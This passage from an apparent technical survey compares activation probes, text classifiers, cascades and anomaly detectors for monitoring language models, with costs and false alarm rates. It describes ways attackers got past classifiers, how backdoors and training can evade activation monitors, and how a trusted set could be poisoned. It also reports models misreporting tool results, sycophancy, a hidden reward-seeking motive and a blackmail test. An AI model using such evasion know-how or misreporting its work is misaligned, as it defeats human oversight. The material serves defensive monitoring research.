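| Attention probe | 88% | 0% | 36% | 2.4% | 43% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29% | 3.3% | 36% |
| Attention probe with windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26% | 2.4% | 42% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32% | 11% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 14% | 8.7% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.2% | 27% | 11% | 42% |

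Training on long prompts detected long attacks slightly better than the windows did, but training took 22 times as much compute. The smaller text classifier, Flash-Lite, missed more than half of the long attacks.

The probe with windows did better than Flash on long attacks and known jailbreaks, but Flash missed about half as many multi-turn and rewritten attacks as the probe. Flash also flagged 14% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, twice as many as the probe. The team's overall measure gives false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. By that measure, the error was 2.0% for Flash and 2.6% for the probe, but the uncertainty is too large to show which is better.

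### Anthropic's combined system

The Gemini text classifiers were general-purpose models following a prompt. Anthropic compared probes with text classifiers that it had trained for the task, which is a harder test for the probes.

The first version, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one text classifier for prompts and another for replies. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples that followed a "constitution", a written description of what is harmful and what is allowed. The system increased computation by about 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Attackers found ways around it, such as scattering a request across a piece of code or getting the model to reply in metaphors that made sense only alongside the prompt.

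In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore used a classifier that checks the reply together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute. To reduce this, they first added a smaller text classifier to screen the traffic, then replaced that smaller classifier with a linear probe on activations from every layer of the model.

The probe has to produce a score at every token so that it can stop a reply partway through. But each training label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. The training method therefore averages scores over 16 consecutive tokens and gives each average, $\bar z_t$, a weight in the training loss of

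$$w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. If an exchange had just two averages, −3 and 3, and $\tau$ were 1, the first would get 0.2% of the weight and the second 99.8%. The probe can thus give the harmless opening of a harmful exchange a low score at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a confident mistake gets most of the weight, so training strongly discourages it.

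The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by people whose work was not in the training data. They set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, which beat the smaller text classifier and almost matched the larger one, a finetuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions. An earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed only about as well as a text classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

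Another text classifier, finetuned from Claude Sonnet 4, labeled the probe's training data. The probe was therefore trained to reproduce that classifier's judgments with less compute, and it may have learned some of the classifier's mistakes too.

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends the most suspicious, about 5.5% of traffic, to the finetuned Haiku. The score for those exchanges is

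$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{text}}$$

The table compares the four systems, with computing costs given relative to the researchers' own version of the two-classifier design. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
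|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving is clear, but the evidence of better protection is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, and five in 569,000 on the system with two text classifiers. At the second rate, they would have expected to find between one and two in the final system, so finding one is consistent with no improvement. Human testing may also underestimate how vulnerable these systems are. Anthropic later reported that an automated attacker matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons on its biological weapons classifiers. The final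 system also refused slightly more real traffic than the two systems before it.

### Why two detectors can beat one

Combining two detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each gives harmless conversations an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 2, with normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1. At a 1% false positive rate, either detector alone would catch 37% of harmful conversations. The average of their two scores would catch 69% if their errors were independent, but only 41% if their errors had a correlation of 0.8.

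This fits what Cunningham and colleagues found. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger text classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the larger text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. The researchers chose each combination's weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the larger text classifier.

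A cascade gets some of this benefit without running both detectors on every conversation, but the second stage can't catch a case it never receives. In the example, a first stage that sent 5.5% of harmless conversations to the second stage would send only 66% of harmful ones, so the cascade couldn't reach the 69% that the average catches. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold. False alarms at that stage cost money, but they don't interrupt users as long as the second stage clears them.

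Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe classified prompts below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper one as harmful, and a Gemini model classified the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini Flash produced fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash for every prompt, although the error bars overlap. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased errors, which means the probe was right more often than Flash on those extra prompts.

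Activations and text can also be combined in one model. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders* (2025), OpenAI's interpretability team asked a model about the behavior they were looking for, then applied a probe to its activations. This worked better than either the question or a probe alone and needed few labeled examples, but it takes extra computing because the model has to process the question.

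### What does a cascade cost?

If the first stage costs $c_1$ per conversation, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $p$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$c_1+p\,c_2$$

Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day and a text classifier costs $2 per thousand. The table uses the proportions from Anthropic's systems, where the smaller text classifier costs a third as much as the larger one and passes on 10% of traffic, while the probe passes on 5.5%. The table assumes the probe costs one 20,000th as much as the text classifier. That is roughly the compute ratio Cunningham and colleagues estimate between a probe on all layers of one of Google's Gemma 3 models and a text classifier with 4 billion parameters (377,000 arithmetic operations per token compared with 8 billion).

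| Design | First stage, per day | Second stage, per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier on everything | – | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Smaller text classifier, then 10% to the larger | $6,667 | $2,000 | $8,667 |
| Probe, then 5.5% to the text classifier | $1 | $1,100 | $1,101 |
| Probe, then 15% to the text classifier | $1 | $3,000 | $3,001 |

The invented prices don't affect the ratios. The third design costs about an eighth as much as the second, which matches the reduction Anthropic reported. In the second design, most of the money goes to screening. With a probe, nearly all of it goes to the second stage, so halving the share of traffic passed on would nearly halve the bill.

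A cascade's cost also depends on the length of the prompts it passes on. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade with Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. If every prompt cost the same, the cascade would be passing about 2% of prompts to Flash. It could pass on a larger share for the same money if those prompts were shorter than average.

### A probe trained on a million examples

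Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe monitors Beam, the company's language model, for help with cyberattacks. It is designed to find the harmful part of a long session in which the model acts as an agent. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe how it works. For each token, the probe takes the 5,120 numbers entering one middle layer and reduces them to 64 features. It then updates a memory of 128 numbers using a minGRU, a simple recurrent network. In its standard form, the update is

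$$s_t=(1-g_t)\odot s_{t-1}+g_t\odot c_t$$

where $s_t$ is the memory after token $t$, $c_t$ is new content computed from that token's features, and $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. The gate $g_t$, also computed from the features, holds numbers between 0 and 1. Where the gate is 0.1, the memory keeps 90% of its old value, so something suspicious can affect the score many tokens later. A final linear step turns the memory into a score. The whole probe has about 350,000 parameters.

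A language model produced the labels. It divided each session into chunks, such as a request, an action or an explanation, then answered a series of questions about each chunk based on Reflection AI's cyber policy. A chunk got no label if uncertain answers could lead to different conclusions. The result was 1.04 million labeled chunks from about 52,000 sessions. Just over half of the sessions were deployment data, and the rest came from outside suppliers or from an automated attacker that tried to get models to do harmful things.

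Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with general-purpose language models that scored each chunk after reading it and the conversation so far. They set thresholds to flag at most 5% or 1% of harmless sessions in a validation set. The table shows results on new sessions for Iris and Kimi K3, a language model from Moonshot AI.

| Result | Iris, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Iris, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
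|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

In the main comparison, Iris scored 93.1% against 72.7%, but it also flagged more harmless chunks. Most of those were in harmful sessions, where it flagged 21% of the harmless chunks, compared with 0.8% in sessions that were harmless throughout. Some of these flagged chunks looked harmful when the researchers read them, so their labels may have been wrong.

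For an operator who only wants to know which sessions to review, Iris and Kimi K3 perform almost equally well at the 5% setting. Iris has a real lead at the 1% setting, but the best text monitor there was GLM-5.3 Flash rather than Kimi K3, and it caught 73.3% of harmful sessions.

The comparison also favors Iris because the same labeling process produced both its training data and the test labels. Iris was trained on a million examples of how that process applies the policy, while each text monitor had only a written prompt and made one judgment per chunk. A text classifier finetuned on the same labels would be a fairer comparison, and Anthropic's probe performed slightly worse than such a classifier.

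Results on other data were mixed. At the 5% setting, Iris flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. The three text monitors flagged between 0% and 0.09%, but they scored whole sessions instead of following them token by token. On single requests at the 1% setting, Iris caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2% of harmless ones. GLM-5.3 Flash caught 62.2% of harmful requests and flagged 0.27% of harmless ones.

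At the 1% setting, Iris caught 92% of harmful sessions made by the automated attacker but 73% of those from deployment data, even though more than half its training sessions came from deployment data. A test on synthetic attacks alone would have greatly overstated how well it detects harmful sessions.

### Asking the model to assess itself

Anthropic has also found a way to run a text monitor with little compute. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) follow each of Claude's replies with a short instruction to assess the conversation. The assessment includes whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason.

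Self-assessment takes little extra computing because the model keeps intermediate results from the earlier conversation in its KV cache. It processes only the new instruction and writes a few tokens, while a separate text classifier has to process the whole conversation. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, puts the extra computing at under 2%.

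At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger text classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it labeled high priority. These figures measure agreement with another model, so kinds of harm that both models miss don't lower the figures for self-assessment.

Self-assessment works better in larger models. 凤凰网 reports that across four model sizes, recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. Self-assessment also worked on some harms left out of its training. When Anthropic removed all examples of financial fraud, recall on fraud remained at 80% to 90% or more. The text classifiers in MOOD did much worse on unseen failures, but the two tests are very different. Fraud is a kind of harm that a large model has already learned about, whereas MOOD included assistants that falsely reported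 what they had done.

Self-assessment was much less useful for blocking attacks as they happened, reducing their success rate only from 79% to 54%. Anthropic instead runs it in the background and groups the results by customer each night. It refers customers whose conversations repeatedly raise serious flags to the safety team. Zhang and colleagues say that since June 2026 this has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

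The method is designed to detect misuse by customers, which the model usually has no reason to hide. But a model that is itself misbehaving covertly might give a false assessment. A probe doesn't rely on what the model writes, which is partly why probes are appealing for problems such as reward hacking.

### Delay, hardware and updates

A probe can score a reply at every token, while a text classifier usually checks it in batches or after it is finished. The probe's alarm may still come late. In Alfano and colleagues' tests at the 5% setting, Iris raised its first alarm before the first harmful chunk in 10% of harmful sessions, during it in 56%, and after it in 28%. It raised no alarm in the other 6%.

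A probe that needs little computation can still slow down the service it monitors. Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four GPUs for 64 simultaneous users and held back each token until its score arrived. When the probe shared one of those GPUs, the service produced 4.8% fewer tokens, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With a fifth GPU for the probe, output fell by only 0.6%, but output per GPU fell by about 20% because the service was using 25% more GPUs. Sharing therefore uses the hardware much more efficiently, unless the fifth GPU can also do other work.

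Text classifiers are easier to update than probes. An operator can change a general-purpose model's instructions in minutes, and Anthropic can update a trained classifier by revising the constitution, generating new examples and training again. A probe needs new labels when the policy changes. Alfano and colleagues hope to develop probes that accept written instructions, but Iris has one fixed policy. A text classifier can also monitor several models, while a probe works only with the model whose activations it was fitted to, so each new model needs a new probe.

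### What carries over to anomaly detectors?

Most methods that detect unusual activations also need little computation. For an activation vector of 4,096 numbers, a Mahalanobis distance with a full covariance matrix takes about 34 million operations. That is about 90 times as many as the probe in Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, but less than 1% of what the small text classifier needs for one token. Functional attribution is an exception because it is far slower.

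Long inputs would cause the same problems for anomaly detectors. A detector that averages its scores over a prompt would miss a short attack among hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens, and one that uses the highest score would raise more false alarms as prompts get longer. Scoring only the last token avoids both problems, but it works only if that token's activation still contains some trace of the attack.

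An anomaly detector is easier to refit for a new model because it needs no labels. However, an operator can't ban a new kind of request just by describing it. If such requests are already common in the trusted set, the detector will keep treating them as normal until someone removes them from that set.

The accuracy of these probes doesn't carry over to anomaly detectors, because it comes from labels. Iris was still improving as its developers approached a million labeled chunks, and a detector couldn't learn from a set of trusted examples where Reflection AI draws the line between testing a network's security and attacking it. But an anomaly detector doesn't learn a text classifier's mistakes from its labels, so its errors might be more independent of the classifier's than a probe's are. The best evidence for this so far is the modest gain in MOOD from adding Mahalanobis distance to a text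 classifier.

A cascade could make a high false positive rate affordable. In the cost example, running the text classifier on every conversation costs $20,000 a day. If the layerwise detector, which has a false positive rate of 12% to 16%, screened conversations first, the text classifier would cost $2,400 to $3,200 a day.

Unforeseen kinds of misbehavior are a harder problem for the second stage. A text classifier trained on known harms would probably clear them even after the anomaly detector had flagged them. Combining the two scores would let a very unusual activation raise an alarm even when the text looked harmless, but it would also raise alarms for unusual cases that were harmless. The second stage could instead be a capable model with broad instructions to find out why a case is unusual. OpenAI's internal system already has an investigative agent as one of its later layers.

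## How many false alarms would there be at deployment scale?

A detector that does well in tests can still raise mostly false alarms in deployment, because misbehavior is rare. If a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them are bad, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would raise 90 true alarms a day and about 100,000 false ones. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, it would still raise about 1,000 false alarms a day.

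### The share of alarms that are true

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. It depends on recall, $r$, and the false positive rate, $f$, but also on the share of conversations that are bad, $\pi$:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

In the example, $\pi$ is only 0.001%, so true alarms make up a large share of all alarms only if $f$ is tiny. The table is based on a person taking five minutes to check each alarm and working eight hours a day.

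| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are true | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 1,040 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in 112 | 105 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 11 |
| 0.001% | 100 | about half | 2 |

The table uses 90% recall throughout, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold misses more bad conversations. If scores for harmless and bad conversations both followed normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate would have about 46% recall at 0.01% and 26% at 0.001%.

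Very low false positive rates are also hard to measure. Feng and colleagues set MOOD's thresholds using 2,160 safe conversations, so about 22 of them exceed the 1% threshold. That set is too small for setting a 0.01% threshold, because on average less than one conversation would exceed it. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a developer would need to test about 30,000 harmless conversations without an alarm, and those conversations would have to resemble future traffic.

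### Adding a second stage

A second stage can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a reviewer model with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate checks everything the detector flags at its 1% setting. If their errors are independent, the reviewer confirms about 86 of the 90 true alarms and only 1,000 of the 100,000 false ones.

However, some harmless conversations are likely to fool both. For example, a teacher might ask for an explanation of how a real computer virus spread. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two false positive rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two systems' alarms on harmless conversations, the share of harmless conversations that both flag is

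$$f_1f_2+\rho\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)}$$

The same formula gives the share of bad conversations that both flag, with recall in place of the false positive rates. The table uses the same correlation for harmless and bad conversations.

| Correlation | True alarms left | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | 1,000 | 1 in 13 |
| 0.05 | 86 | 5,950 | 1 in 70 |
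| 0.1 | 86 | 10,900 | 1 in 127 |
| 0.3 | 87 | 30,700 | 1 in 350 |

If the detector's and reviewer's false positives have a correlation of only 0.1, the system raises 11 times as many false alarms as it would if they were independent, while the number of bad conversations caught hardly changes. The reviewer still flags 1% of harmless conversations overall, but it flags 11% of those the detector has already flagged. An operator should therefore measure the reviewer's false positive rate on the detector's false alarms, because a test on ordinary traffic would make the whole system look much better than it is.

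### New topics, languages and tools

Anomaly detectors are especially prone to false alarms because they also flag harmless inputs that are unusual. By contrast, a probe trained on enough varied labeled examples can learn that harmless conversations come in many languages. The layerwise detector had a false positive rate of 12% to 16% on backdoor tests. At that rate, a service of this size would get 1.2 to 1.6 million false alarms a day.

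Those tests used traffic similar to the trusted set, but real traffic changes, for example when a news event introduces new topics or an expansion abroad brings in new languages. Suppose the service adds a calendar tool whose output looks like nothing in the trusted set. If 0.5% of conversations use the tool and the detector flags all of those conversations, it will raise 50,000 extra false alarms every day.

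According to a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, "unknown unknowns" arise only once models are exposed to the full range of real-world use. Some unusual but harmless inputs presumably also appear only then, so a trusted set collected before launch will leave them out.

If the operator raised the threshold whenever alarms increased, the detector would miss more bad cases. Suppose it always flags the highest-scoring 1% of traffic, and conversations with the calendar tool make up 0.9% of traffic and score highest. The detector can then flag only about 0.1% of the other conversations. With the normal distributions from before, recall on these other conversations would fall from 90% to about 70%, although the total number of alarms would stay the same.

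Scoring every token adds to the problem. If each of $n$ harmless tokens has a chance $p$ of exceeding the threshold, and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each token independently has a 0.01% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.5% in a harmless conversation of 1,000 tokens and 63% in one of 10,000. The real increase with length should be smaller, because neighboring tokens tend to have similar activations and so high scores cluster together. An operator can also control the false alarm rate per conversation, instead of per token, by setting the threshold from the highest score in each harmless conversation. But this works only for conversations of similar length, because a long session with an AI agent would still have more chances to raise an alarm.

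### MOOD's test on Swahili

To measure the effect of harmless novelty, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and kept the same 1% thresholds. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B, with recall averaged over the seven unseen failures and the familiar kinds of harm.

| Monitor | Average recall | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier alone | 38.8% | 0% |
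| With stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Mahalanobis distance made the monitor almost unusable in Swahili, while perplexity gave most of the same gain in recall with about a ninth of the false alarms. The text classifier didn't flag any of these harmless conversations, but in the combined score a large distance can outweigh the classifier's confidence that a conversation is harmless. The researchers tuned the weight on the distance only on familiar conversations, so they couldn't see that it was too high for harmless conversations in a new language.

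Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the trusted set cut the false positive rate from 98.4% to 7.6% and left average recall unchanged. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove false alarms once they have checked that the cases are harmless. But 7.6% is still more than seven times the intended rate. If 100,000 of the 10 million daily conversations were in Swahili, false alarms among them would fall from 98,400 a day to 7,600. The test also covered only one kind of unfamiliar input, and the conversations were machine translations that probably resemble one another. A service with hundreds of new topics and tools would need examples of each.

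A simplified calculation shows how 20 examples can matter in a trusted set of many thousands. Suppose the Swahili activations are all shifted in the same direction from the trusted average, and that this shift has a Mahalanobis distance of $D$. If Swahili then makes up a small share $\varepsilon$ of the trusted set, the squared distance of the shift becomes approximately

$$\frac{D^2}{1+\varepsilon D^2}$$

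If $D$ is 100 and 20 of the 40,000 examples are in Swahili, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0005 and the squared distance falls from 10,000 to about 1,667, so the distance falls from 100 to about 41. A few extreme examples have a large effect because the direction had almost no variance without them, so they account for most of its variance once they are included.

### What could the additions hide?

The new examples make the detector less sensitive to every shift along the same line, in either direction, by a factor of about 2.4 in the example. They don't teach it to recognize Swahili, so misbehavior that shifts activations along that line also becomes harder to detect. For example, if the model represents Swahili and the related language Zulu similarly, the additions would make jailbreaks written in Zulu look more normal.

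The unchanged recall in MOOD doesn't rule this out, because it was measured on the original test sets and doesn't show how well the detector finds misbehavior in Swahili or similar languages. A developer who adds Swahili examples should also test the detector on harmful Swahili conversations.

One alternative is to give the new examples their own center, as Lee and colleagues did for each class of image. The Swahili conversations would then look normal without widening the cloud around the English ones, but any misbehavior close to the new center would look normal too.

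A larger danger is that someone adds misbehavior to the trusted set by mistake. Suppose a model says it created a playlist although the tool failed, and the detector flags the conversation. A hurried reviewer reads a polite confirmation, marks the conversation as harmless and adds it to the trusted set. After a few more such mistakes, the detector would stop flagging false reports of this kind. Reviewers are most likely to add misbehavior that they don't recognize as bad, which is what an anomaly detector is supposed to catch.

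Letting a text classifier approve additions automatically would make this worse. The classifier in MOOD caught less than 1% of false reports about tools, so it would have approved nearly all of them. To limit the damage, a developer could keep a set of known bad cases and rescore them after every addition, but this can't protect against kinds of misbehavior that nobody has identified.

### Checking what the probes did not flag

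Operators can see false alarms but not missed cases. OpenAI addresses this in its internal monitoring of AI agents, which it described in October 2026. A reviewer model receives the cases that activation probes flag, plus a random sample of activity that they did not flag. Further automated investigation and a human response can follow.

The sample measures how much misbehavior gets past the probes. If reviewers find 5 bad cases in a random 1% of the unflagged activity, the probes have probably missed about 500. Comparing this with the number the probes caught gives an estimate of recall on real activity, without relying on a test set that may not resemble it. The missed cases can also serve as new training examples.

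Reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations is a good way to estimate recall when bad conversations are common, but a poor one when they are rare. In the example with 10 million conversations, a detector with 90% recall misses 10 bad conversations a day. If reviewers read a random 1% of the unflagged conversations, or about 99,000, they would find a missed case only about once every ten days. If they found none in a day, there could still be up to about 300 missed cases, so true recall could be as low as 23%. After 100 days, they would have found about 10 missed cases, enough to estimate recall at roughly 83% to 95%. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were bad, they would find about 10 missed cases on the first day.

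The reviewer's own false alarms can make such an estimate far too high. At a 1% false positive rate, the reviewer would flag about 990 harmless conversations in each day's sample. Anyone who took those flags at face value would conclude that the detector missed about 99,000 bad conversations a day instead of 10. A more careful investigation therefore has to confirm each flag before it counts as a miss. That investigation can correct false alarms, but it can't find cases the reviewer failed to flag, so if the probes and the reviewer miss the same kind of misbehavior, the probes will look better than they are.

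An operator can make a sample more informative by drawing more of it from conversations just below the threshold, where missed cases are probably most common. The operator then has to weight each missed case by one divided by its chance of being sampled. For example, if the operator reviews half of the conversations in one score range and 1% in another, each miss found counts as 2 in the first range and 100 in the second.

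OpenAI also tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. These provide many more bad cases than a random sample would, but the recorded incidents include only cases that somebody already found. According to the post on OpenAI's alignment blog, users often react differently, consciously or not, when a reply hasn't helped them, and reasoning models can use these reactions to find misbehavior that the users didn't notice. This could reveal failures that activation detectors miss, but not when an agent works for hours without a user.

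### What can a reviewer see?

A reviewer who receives a conversation with an anomaly score of 67 doesn't know what to look for. Highlighting the tokens that raised the score would help. When Feng and colleagues plotted perplexity token by token, many of the flattering words in sycophantic replies stood out. Similar highlighting could show reviewers the few unusual words in a false report about a tool, even when those words barely affect the conversation's average.

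Mahalanobis distance can also be split into parts. If $z_i$ is how many standard deviations an activation lies from the mean along principal component $i$, the squared distance is

$$D^2=\sum_i z_i^2$$

The reviewer could see the largest terms, along with the texts that lie furthest along the same directions. If all those texts are in Swahili, the language probably caused the alarm. If hundreds of directions each contribute a little, the list won't help much. A direction that separates Swahili from English may also represent several other things.

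### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a short text that a reviewer can read. It uses two modified copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, takes an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, takes only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train both copies to minimize the average of

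$$\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h))\rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the original activation, AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. A description earns a high reward if the reconstructor can use it to rebuild the activation accurately, so nobody has to label what the activation means.

The verbalizer wrote nonsense when the researchers started from an unmodified model, so they first trained both copies on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, then used reinforcement learning to improve the reconstruction. The finished NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstruction, which suggests the information was mostly in their ordinary meaning rather than in a hidden code.

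In one example of how this could help a reviewer, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. A text monitor could detect the mismatch but not the reason for it. The NLA descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where Claude gave the answer, and the researchers took this as a sign that it had registered the discrepancy but not planned to deceive. A separate method that traces influences inside the model supported the idea that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool.

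### How far can a reviewer trust the descriptions?

NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. A reviewer can check a claim about the conversation against its text, but can't check a claim about the model's thinking that way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, advises reading the descriptions for themes and confirming important findings by other methods.

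NLAs would also raise false alarms if an operator used them to search for misbehavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. They generated NLA descriptions for 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing tests for AI models. The descriptions probably reflected the subject of the conversation rather than a suspicion. With only 50 transcripts, the true false positive rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%.

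A sample of only 50 tokens can also miss the relevant ones. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the method found suspicion less often than Claude openly expressed it, apparently because the sample often skipped the few tokens where the suspicion appeared. A detector that scores every token could show the operator which tokens to examine.

Compute is another reason to use NLAs only on flagged conversations. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write. Describing every token of 10 million conversations a day, at 1,000 tokens each, would take 5 trillion tokens. Describing ten activations from each of 1,000 flagged conversations would take 5 million tokens, a million times fewer.

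NLAs have had modest success in harder investigations. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden motive of doing whatever it believed its training would reward. This led to odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. AI investigators without access to the training data discovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, compared with less than 3% using other tools. The choice of layer also mattered, since the text from an NLA at a later layer often mentioned particular habits but not the motive behind them.

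An innocent description is therefore weak evidence that an alarm was false, and it is probably especially weak for anomaly detectors. The researchers warn that a model with a planted backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger, even when other methods can detect it. NLA training also mainly rewards descriptions of directions in which activations vary a lot, because these affect the reconstruction most. Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions in which activations vary little, so the verbalizer may leave out what raised the alarm. A reviewer could check for this by scoring the reconstructed activation with the same detector. If the reconstruction looks normal, the description has probably left out the anomaly.

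## What happens when someone works against the detector?

Most published tests of activation detectors use jailbreaks and backdoors that were not designed to avoid the detector. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the detector and tries to avoid it, is harder to stop. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reports that attacks aimed at activation monitors have defeated them, including monitors based on Mahalanobis distance.

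A user can write prompts to evade a detector, a developer can plant a backdoor designed to look normal, and training can reward a model for avoiding detection.

| Source of pressure | What can change | When | Feedback from the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Only the prompts | After the operator has set up the detector | Whether a reply gets blocked |
| Developer who plants a backdoor | The model's weights and training data | Usually before the defender fits a detector | Usually none |
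| Training | The model's weights | Throughout training | A score for every example, if scores affect the reward |

Training can work against a detector even if nobody intends it to. If a model earns more reward when the detector raises no alarm, training tends to reinforce whatever prevents alarms.

### A cyber probe on replayed attacks

Alfano and colleagues tested Iris, the probe that monitors Reflection AI's model Beam for help with cyberattacks, on attacks by Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Shade first attacked Beam without the probe. The researchers then replayed the successful attacks and counted an attack as blocked if Iris flagged it by the end of the reply in which it succeeded.

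The estimated success rate fell from 8.27% of attempts to 0.56%, so the probe caught about 93% of the attacks that had worked. Most alarms came before Beam began its answer. The threshold was set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions.

The protection looks less complete when the results are grouped by prohibited behavior, because an attacker who wants one particular behavior and can keep trying needs only one undetected success. Shade had tried to get Beam to carry out 88 prohibited behaviors and had succeeded at least once on 77. With Iris in place, 16 still had at least one success that the probe missed.

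If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average without the probe and about 179 with it. Iris would flag about 14 otherwise successful attacks before missing one, so an operator who reviews alarms by account would have many chances to notice a persistent attacker, unless the attacker spread the attempts over many accounts.

Shade received no feedback from Iris, so the replay doesn't show what an attacker could achieve against the live system. The attacks had been selected for getting past Beam's own safeguards, but not for getting past the probe. Someone attacking the live system would see which attempts failed and could concentrate on the others, so 0.56% is closer to the success rate they would start with than the one they could eventually reach.

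A replay also uses a conversation that has already happened. If Iris had stopped a reply halfway through a long session, the attacker's next message would have been different, and the recording can't show what would have followed.

Anthropic's human testers provided stronger evidence because they attacked a system that already included a probe, and they found only one serious vulnerability. But both tests used probes trained on labeled attacks, not anomaly detectors. An anomaly detector would have to catch an attacker who was trying to look ordinary.

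### Backdoors built to look normal

Functional attribution checks whether small changes to a model's parameters affect new and trusted inputs in similar ways. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report that it still detected backdoors in models built to hide them from activation detectors, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 even where those detectors failed.

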